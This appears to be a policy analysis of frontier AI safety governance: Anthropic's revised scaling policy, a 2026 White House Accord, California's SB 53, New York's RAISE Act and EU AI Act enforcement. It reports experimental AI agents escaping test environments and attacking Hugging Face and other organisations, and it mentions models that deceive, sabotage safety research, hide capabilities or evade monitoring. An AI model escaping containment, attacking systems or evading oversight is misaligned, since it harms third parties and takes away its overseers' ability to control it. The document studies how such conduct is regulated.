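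Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, which for now means one that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one year, in two situations. If it is clearly ahead of every competitor, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its close competitors can already make such an argument, it will wait until it matches them. The policy contains no promise to delay in the case people worry about most, where a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind.

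Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. Each developer might accept a pause if all of them paused, but none wants to pause alone. If one careful developer pauses while the others continue, the world may be no safer, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose influence and the ability to do useful research.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) adds that its thresholds proved harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but those results didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies also gave unclear results, and stronger models were available by the time they finished. Governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards the old policy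 would have required. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the purpose of the policy.

The old policy may also have discouraged candour, because Anthropic could face expensive safeguards or a pause if it declared that a model had crossed a threshold. Its new Risk Reports, due every three to six months, are meant to remove this disincentive by letting the company admit that risks are high while explaining why it is going ahead. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments.

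Critics reply that the pause pledge was useful even if Anthropic was unlikely to pause. Williams and Freund argue that it gave Anthropic more to lose by releasing a model without adequate safeguards, and that governments would have learned far more from an actual pause than they can from a published report. Other companies may copy the weaker promise but not the new reports. And if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should, by its own reasoning, push harder for regulation.

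Some critics also felt misled because they had taken the pledge to be binding. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that this impression was easy to form, although the company had always been able to revise the policy. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting the impression. They still ended up more favourable than they began, partly because Anthropic hadn't lowered any existing safeguard and partly because they prefer honesty about limits to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

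The collective action argument is strong, and announcing the change in advance was better than quietly breaking the pledge later. But Anthropic concedes that it had not yet faced the situation it fears, in which it pauses while less careful rivals race ahead. The company dropped the promise because of a forecast that no outsider had to approve. Under the policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. Anthropic does publish each new version with a record of what changed, and the changelog in a later edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions by 8 July.

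### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose text is called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that three of the six companies had recently disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments.

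The Indian newspaper The Tribune published most of the text. Each company agrees to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
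3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law over time.

The text states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", but it doesn't specify who may demand an explanation if a company does this badly, or who pays for the damage. The board committee comes closest to a forum in Bovens's sense, since it can question managers, but it is part of the company, and the Accord doesn't require it to report to the public.

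According to the National Law Review, the Accord also creates no penalties, names no federal agency to supervise the companies, and sets no qualifications, independence rules or testing methods for auditors. The publication adds that the Accord doesn't require companies to publish the audits or specify what the board committee should do when an auditor finds a serious problem. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it a start. Trump also told reporters that outsiders would find it very hard to get into such complex models, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

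The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, likes the Accord's flexibility but asks who would decide whether a company's controls are "robust". It also worries that an agreement with no stated limits on enforcement gives the government wide discretion to punish companies it dislikes. A new developer that never signed the Accord would not be bound by it. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign. Both companies had signed the 2023 commitments.

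The Accord improves on those earlier commitments by giving specific people the job of checking. But it is weaker on disclosure, because the 2023 signatories at least promised to publish their safety tests. None of the four layers mentions protecting model weights, where the scores were lowest.

### The deadlines set on 3 December

The Accord had no timetable until members of the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December 2026. The broadcaster CNA reports the dates the White House announced. It lists SpaceX as a participant, while the Accord lists xAI.

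| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire the external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for internal technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have the independent board committee meet and review compliance with the Accord |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place |

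The White House statement, quoted in the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), describes the December announcement as "a roadmap and timeline" for controls that monitor models in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. A company can therefore meet the December deadline by saying when it will build the controls.

The deadlines are also awkwardly ordered. Each company must hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, though the auditor would presumably use those standards. The board committee's compliance review is due the same day as the standards, so the committee may have little to review. The announced terms set no deadline for finishing an audit and no consequence for missing a deadline.

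Still, the Accord's deadlines make it easier to check than the 2023 commitments were. A reporter can ask a company on 1 January whether it has hired an auditor or held a committee meeting, and the answer is a matter of fact. As of 4 December, none of the deadlines had passed.

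## US state laws that hold developers to their own published safety plans

A company that misses one of the Accord's deadlines breaks no law, but California and New York have made safety frameworks a legal duty. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has approved a similar law, SB 315, which also requires outside evaluation.

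### How California arrived at SB 53

SB 53 is state senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at such a law. His first bill, SB 1047, would have placed duties on auditors and suppliers of computing power as well as on developers, and required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and commissioned a study from a group of experts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which resulted from that study, based its principles on the phrase "trust but verify".

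SB 53 requires much less. In July 2025, legislators added a requirement that developers hire an outside evaluator, but they removed it before the final vote, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank. CSIS finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while proposals close to what companies already did became law. SB 53's opening findings state that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

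### Which companies and which harms

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later training counts towards the total, so a developer that uses 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for post-training exceeds the threshold. The law applies as soon as a developer starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold, so the company can work out its duties before the model exists.

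The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue is easy to check, but this threshold would exclude a new company with billions in investment and few customers. Computing power is also an imperfect measure, because some developers can build a dangerous model with less of it. The legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

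The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
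- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risk from information already available elsewhere in similar form, and a fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

These limits exclude most everyday harm. SB 53 would not cover the hospital tool that leaves a drug allergy out of a patient's notes, even if the same fault injured a hundred patients in different hospitals. But the law regulates how developers manage risk, so a company can break it before anyone is hurt.

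### What a developer must publish and report

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters:

1. following national and international standards and industry best practice
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them
3. reducing the risks that those assessments reveal
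4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
5. using outsiders to assess the risks and the safeguards
6. updating the framework
7. protecting unreleased model weights
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents, which developers generally have 15 days to report to the state
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff follow these processes
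10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including from models that get around oversight.

The law requires a company to describe its approach to each matter but does not require that approach to be strict. For instance, a company must discuss outside assessment in its framework, but it does not have to get one.

The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. It does not need the state's permission, even to weaken a promise. For example, a company could remove a pledge to pause from its SB 53 framework, as Anthropic did from its Responsible Scaling Policy, if it explained why.

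Developers must also publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. Smaller frontier developers must include basic information such as the model's intended uses, any restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took to follow their framework. A system card can serve as the report.

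Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. Before publishing, developers can redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but they must describe the kind of information removed and keep the full version for five years.

Developers need no transparency report for models they use only internally. But large developers must send the California Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries partly fill the gap in outsiders' knowledge that Kwon and Casper described. However, they are exempt from public-records law, and OES sees only the company's own summary. The clause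 that lets OES pass reports to other parts of government lists incident reports and employee reports but not these summaries, so it is unclear whether the state's Attorney General would see them.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the law's penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish a required document or report an incident, makes a forbidden statement, or does not follow its own framework. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they must also publish transparency reports and report incidents.

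SB 53 does not let OES or the Attorney General inspect a model or send a framework back for improvement. The Attorney General has to learn of a breach from published documents, from employees (whom the law protects against retaliation), or by using investigative powers under other laws.

### One law, two plans

SB 53 can reward a company for promising little, a risk that Coglianese and Lazer's analysis predicts. Suppose there are two large frontier developers, Alder and Birch. Alder's framework contains this promise: "If a model breaks into our simulated company network in more than two of ten attempts, we will not release it until an outside team has spent four weeks attacking its safeguards." Birch's framework is vaguer: "We assess each model's cyber capabilities before release and apply safeguards proportionate to the risk." Each company then trains a model that breaks into the network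 in four of ten attempts. At each company, staff test the safeguards for a week and find nothing alarming, and the company releases the model.

Alder has broken the law, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty. Birch has probably complied, because it assessed the model and applied safeguards it considered proportionate. Yet the two companies did the same thing, and their models pose the same danger to the public. Alder could probably have avoided a penalty by deleting the four-week rule the day before release, then publishing the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

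The Attorney General's one argument against Birch is that its framework does not describe how it sets thresholds. The statute requires that description, and failing to publish a compliant framework is itself a violation. But Birch could answer this by adding a sentence such as "Our safety committee sets thresholds for each model in the light of all relevant evidence." That sentence describes an approach to thresholds, and the statute sets no standard for how good the approach must be.

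This design keeps the flexibility that makes planning rules attractive. Publication also lets customers, journalists and researchers see that Birch has promised less than Alder, and a company that weakens its framework has to explain why in public. But Stelling and colleagues had already found the frameworks that followed the Seoul summit too vague to predict what a company would do, and SB 53 gives developers a legal reason to keep them vague.

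### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

About six weeks after California's law took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken it by violating the company's own Preparedness Framework. The allegation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software that OpenAI released in February 2026 and the first it classified as "High" for cybersecurity.

Fortune (2026) reported that month that the disputed clause in OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards against misalignment for models with high cyber risk. These are meant to stop models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their true capabilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before the release.

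OpenAI replied that the group had misread the clause, though it also called the wording "ambiguous". It pointed to the safety report it released with the model, which said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said it believed it was complying with the law. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

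The two sides therefore disagree about whether a "High" cyber rating was enough to require the safeguards, or whether the model also had to be capable of long-range autonomy. If both conditions applied, OpenAI may not have needed the safeguards. OpenAI's admission that the clause was ambiguous makes the Midas Project's reading more reasonable, but it also makes a breach harder to prove.

OpenAI's good faith would help it in only part of a case under SB 53. The law excuses a false statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. It has no such exception for a company that breaks its framework, so a court would have to decide what the clause meant.

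OpenAI put its explanation in a report on a single model, which may also matter. OpenAI had no further duty if the explanation only clarified the framework, but if it materially changed the framework, the company had 30 days to publish a new version with a justification.

The Midas Project, which campaigns on this issue, argues in Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the GPT-5.3-Codex case fits a pattern in which commitments seem to give way when they conflict with releasing a model. It also complains that developers are "writing the (largely inadequate) standards they're graded against". The case is weak evidence of a pattern while the meaning of the clause is unsettled. The complaint about who writes the standards does not depend on the case, because SB 53 explicitly has developers write them.

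A similar argument followed in July, after experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2026) that the model involved seemed to meet the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework. At that level, the framework requires certain safeguards before development can continue. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, agreed. SB 53 would still apply even though OpenAI had deployed the model only internally, because the law requires frameworks to cover internal use.

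### What the Attorney General has done since

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month. In the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), he described a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents, along with general monitoring of the AI industry's compliance with state law.

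On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, not SB 53. The accusations still overlap with SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists the same two claims. Unfair-competition law covers unlawful business practices, so the state could in principle use a breach of SB 53 to support its case.

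The broader laws probably appeal to Bonta because they offer stronger remedies. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, whereas SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for a civil penalty. A nuisance claim also does not require him to show that OpenAI broke a particular clause of its framework. But the court then has to decide how dangerous testing must be to be unlawful, without a published plan to judge it against.

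OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The office disagrees, and Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports its complaint that the scope of the problem remains unclear because OpenAI has not answered detailed questions. If so, SB 53's disclosures had not shown the state the full scope of the problem more than ten months after the law took effect.

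No court had ruled on the allegations when the suit was reported. As of 4 December 2026, there was no public sign that the Attorney General had sought a penalty under SB 53 itself, over GPT-5.3-Codex or anything else.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the original would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". An early version of the bill had required outside evaluation, but CSIS reports that legislators removed this after fierce opposition, much as California's legislators had.

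The amended Act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as SB 53 and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A developer that complies in California will therefore have done much of the work needed to comply in New York. The main difference is that New York is creating an office to supervise developers within its Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates banks and insurers. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this office can make rules.

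The law firm Davis Polk explains that the office and the state's Attorney General will each enforce some of the duties. Large developers must also register. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, they must file a statement of their identity and ownership before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and pay a share of the department's costs.

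| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who writes the framework | The developer | The developer |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement to DFS |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services, generally within 15 days | DFS, within 72 hours |
| Who can make detailed rules | OES, but only to accept federal incident-reporting standards as equivalent | The DFS office |
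| Who enforces | The Attorney General | The DFS office and the Attorney General |
| Developers' contribution to costs | None | A share of DFS's costs, from large developers |

The power to make rules could matter a great deal for a plan like Birch's. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes an authority to adopt whatever rules are needed to implement the Act. The office might require companies to state their thresholds precisely enough for an outsider to tell when a model has crossed one. Developers could argue in court that such a rule goes beyond the Act, so the reach of the rulemaking power is uncertain. The office will also need staff who understand frontier models, and the developers' fees should help pay them.

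### Choices that California has not settled

SB 53's supporters also see it as a way to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues that a government that acts too early may lock in rules that do not work, while one that waits leaves people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by trusting companies to manage their risks while making them disclose evidence that can inform later laws.

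Singer and colleagues also describe the approach as empowering government bodies to verify companies' claims, which fits the law's aim better than its provisions. OES reviews incident reports and receives summaries, but SB 53 gives it no way to test a model to see whether a summary is right. The report calls for a stronger system of evaluation in California. Since working on the report, one contributor has joined OES and another Anthropic, while a member of its advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

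The report identifies three early choices that will shape how the law works. One is which companies to cover. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. The statute directs it to prefer definitions that companies can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. A threshold based on a model's capabilities would track danger more closely than one based on computing power, but a developer cannot be sure of those capabilities until the model has been trained.

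California must also decide how detailed frameworks should be. OES has no general power to set this, so greater detail would have to come from voluntary guidance, lawsuits by the Attorney General, or a new law. Finally, the state must decide how officials should sort incident reports so that they address the serious ones first.

Wiener said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge SB 53 and that the audit requirement might return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The current governor, Gavin Newsom, revived the idea himself in an executive order of 18 September, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). He gave experts two months to recommend changes, and asked them to consider independent verification of the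 frameworks and whether to count losses of control like the Hugging Face attack as critical safety incidents. The order also sped up work under two new laws on outside verifiers and auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405.

The recommendations, which Newsom released on 18 November, propose that the state, not the companies, set baseline safety standards for everyone, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). This would reverse the central choice in SB 53. Alder and Birch would have to meet the same minimum, however little Birch had promised. The legislature would have to pass such a law, and somebody would have to decide what the minimum should be. SB 53 was supposed to supply evidence for such decisions, but OES does not have to begin publishing its annual incident summaries until 1 January 2027.

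## European Union duties for the most capable models

The European Union's AI Act already sets minimum duties like those proposed in California, and it lets a regulator demand documents, test a model and take it off the market. Under the Act, a "provider" is a company that develops a model and places it on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office.

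### Which models carry extra duties

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks. All their providers must document certain information, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Providers have further duties for models with systemic risk, the AI Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models.

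Article 51 presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. The Act has no revenue test, so it can reach a new company with few customers. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computing power if its capabilities are equivalent. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission therefore has the final say on which models the extra duties cover, although it depends on providers to count their operations honestly.

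Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to:

- evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, which include attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, release or use
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

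Article 55 does not specify how much risk may remain after mitigation or how to evaluate, for example, a model's ability to help a terrorist. Providers can turn to a code of practice for those details.

### From a list of risks to a decision

Independent experts wrote the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the AI Office published on 10 July 2025. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments for providers of models with systemic risk. A company that signs must adopt a safety framework, as in California, but the Code sets much more detailed requirements for it.

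Every signatory must first consider the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other risks its model might pose, and write scenarios of how each could lead to harm.

Next, the company analyses each risk. It gathers evidence from sources such as past incidents and expert interviews, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a word like "moderate". The tests must include open-ended exploration, because a fixed set of questions can miss unexpected abilities. Once the model is on the market, the company must keep monitoring it and generally give independent researchers free access, including to a version with few safeguards.

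The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it sets itself. For the four named risks, the criteria must include measurable tiers based on what the model can do, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. The company must justify its tiers and leave a safety margin, because its tests may have underestimated the model and users may find ways around its safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, the company may not go ahead until it adds safeguards and reassesses the model.

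Birch, the imaginary developer that promised California only "safeguards proportionate to the risk", would have to be more precise in the European Union. It might write that cyber risk becomes unacceptable when a model breaks into a simulated company network in more than nine of ten attempts. Its own model, which succeeds in four of ten, would be well below that threshold. Birch would have to explain to the AI Office why four successes in ten are tolerable, but the Code contains no numerical limit that would stop it from setting its threshold at nine in ten when Alder chose two.

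Weakening a framework is somewhat harder in the EU than in California. A signatory must keep its framework at least state of the art, record how and why it changed, and send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. If Alder deleted its four-week testing rule just before a release, it would have to defend the new framework as state of the art.

### What the company tells the AI Office

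Before release, the company writes a Model Report, which resembles a system card but goes in full to the regulator, the AI Office. The report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable, what would make that reasoning fail, and who or what influenced the decision to proceed. It must also contain all test results relevant to the risks and, for each relevant test, at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. These samples let the AI Office see some of the evidence behind a score, and it can ask for more.

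A signatory may remove information from the AI Office's copy only if national security law requires it. The public gets less information, because the signatory must publish summaries of its framework and reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can leave out commercially sensitive details.

The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it sends an interim report with its main justification. People may then use the model for three weeks before the regulator has the complete test results. For its most capable models, the company must update the report at least every six months, unless little has changed or a stronger model is about to replace them.

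The Code also divides responsibility inside the company. A board committee or similar body oversees risk management, while executives who run research or products manage the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors those risks and must not also run research or product development. Somebody else, perhaps the head of internal audit, checks whether the arrangement works and reports to the board. The company can choose a different structure if that suits its size and the risks.

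This arrangement partly addresses Bovens's problem of many hands, because an investigator would know whom to ask about a decision. It does not make those people personally liable, and the company still appoints all of them.

### Who signed and what a signature changes

On 30 July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic committed to signing the Code, and Meta refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. GPAI Safeguards, a website about the Code, reports that Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers systemic risk. xAI did not sign the chapters on transparency and copyright.

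A company that refuses to sign the code still has to obey Article 55. Under the text reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, a provider can use an approved code to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised standard (a European technical standard written at the Commission's request). A provider that uses neither must show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance. Meta, which has not signed, therefore has to devise its own format for its evidence and persuade the Commission that it is good enough, while signatories can use a known one.

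Signing the Code gives companies limited legal protection. Following a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption of compliance, but the Code states that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The AI Office could therefore decide that a signatory completed every step in the Code and still failed to mitigate a risk adequately. Signing also does not create a separate contract that the Commission could enforce, so if a signatory ignores the Code, the Commission has to show a breach of the Act.

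### Powers since August 2026

Until August 2026, the AI Office worked with providers mostly through informal talks. It now has several formal powers, which become more intrusive as a case proceeds.

| Power | When the AI Office or Commission can use it | Known use by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | To check whether a provider complies | Requests to more than 30 companies from August, and further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic |
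| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | None announced |
| Require compliance or safeguards (Article 93) | To correct a breach, or when an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern | None announced |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93) | Where necessary | None announced, though a spokesman raised the possibility |
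| Fine a provider (Article 101) | For an intentional or negligent breach, including refusal to give information or access | None announced |

Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider can be fined for obstructing an investigation even if its model turns out to be safe. SB 53 contains no equivalent penalty.

The AI Office can also get information from sources other than the provider. Companies that build products on a model can file a complaint against its provider, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Employees can use a confidential whistleblower tool.

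### The August requests

The Commission first used these powers in late August, when it sent AI companies requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the requests to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, but this looks too late because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them on 26 August.

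Some requests concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring models already on the market. The Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, said the Commission had not sent these requests to every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026). Other requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published proper summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks.

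These requests appear to have been binding, though their title leaves slight doubt. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, says they were titled "Simple request for information". In other areas of EU law, a company may decline a simple request, though it may not give a misleading answer. Mondaq describes that distinction for certain AI systems, but says that providers of general-purpose models can be fined for ignoring a request. Article 91 also requires the provider to supply the information.

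### OpenAI, Anthropic and the escaped agents

The AI Office faced a harder case over the summer, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. On 11 September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

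In October the Commission asked both companies about the attacks, and it later asked for more detail. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

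The next step would be formal proceedings. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people familiar with the matter as saying that the Commission planned to open them that month, although the decision could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Any case will have to settle whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so some lawyers argue that it does not apply to the models involved. But a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that although the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, they would apply if a model left its test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with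 Hugging Face.

That position is awkward, because the duty to contain a model would begin only once containment had failed. Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that the incidents show a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 partly supports this, since it covers risks from a model's development as well as its release. Signatories to the Code also commit to assessing risks throughout a model's life, including before it reaches the market. But the Code cannot extend the Act, and a court might conclude that Article 55 covers a model's development only if the provider later sells the model in Europe. SB 53 avoids much of this dispute by requiring developers to plan for risks from internal use.

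### Can the AI Office overrule a provider?

A company adopts its own safety framework and then sends it to the AI Office, which has no power to approve it before it takes effect. The Code therefore lacks the prior approval that is part of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation. The Code requires a company to state in its framework whether governments influence the decision to release a model, and through what process, but the company may answer that they have no influence.

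The AI Office can still challenge a company's acceptance criteria afterwards. The Code requires companies to set appropriate criteria and justify them, and Article 55 legally requires them to mitigate systemic risk. If Birch set its limit at nine break-ins out of ten, the AI Office could ask for its reasoning, test the model and conclude that Birch had not done enough. The Commission could then require stronger safeguards or restrict the model, and Birch could contest the decision in the EU's courts.

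The AI Office would have to make the case without an agreed limit, since neither the Act nor the Code defines how much risk is too much. It could win fairly easily if Birch had skipped a test or ignored an obvious danger. If Birch had done careful work but accepted more risk than the AI Office would, the dispute would be about values as well as evidence. In October, Virkkunen seemed to leave this judgement with companies. She said a company should not put a system on the market if it says the system is very dangerous, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

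Challenging a developer's judgement also takes people who understand its models. By June 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Fortune reported on 31 July that the EU was expanding the office, so the number may have grown since. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that an independent scientific panel of 60 experts supports the office and national authorities, and that the office's lead scientific adviser is Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford. The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

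If five companies each released an important model every two months, they would produce 30 Model Reports a year, apart from updates and incident reports. A staff of forty could read these reports, but checking them is much more work, because staff would have to repeat some of the tests and look for dangers the company had missed. On these figures, the AI Office could probably investigate a few models thoroughly each year, but it would have to take most of what providers report on trust.

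### Self-regulation under supervision

The Code is arguably self-regulation under supervision. The company identifies the risks, chooses the tests, sets the limits and decides whether its model is within them. The Code's glossary also defines "best practice" as what providers of these models accept as best, so if all of them test for a danger badly, a company can follow best practice and still miss it.

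The Code also lets a company do less for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. The company must justify the comparison but can base it on its own earlier assessment, as in Anthropic's system cards.

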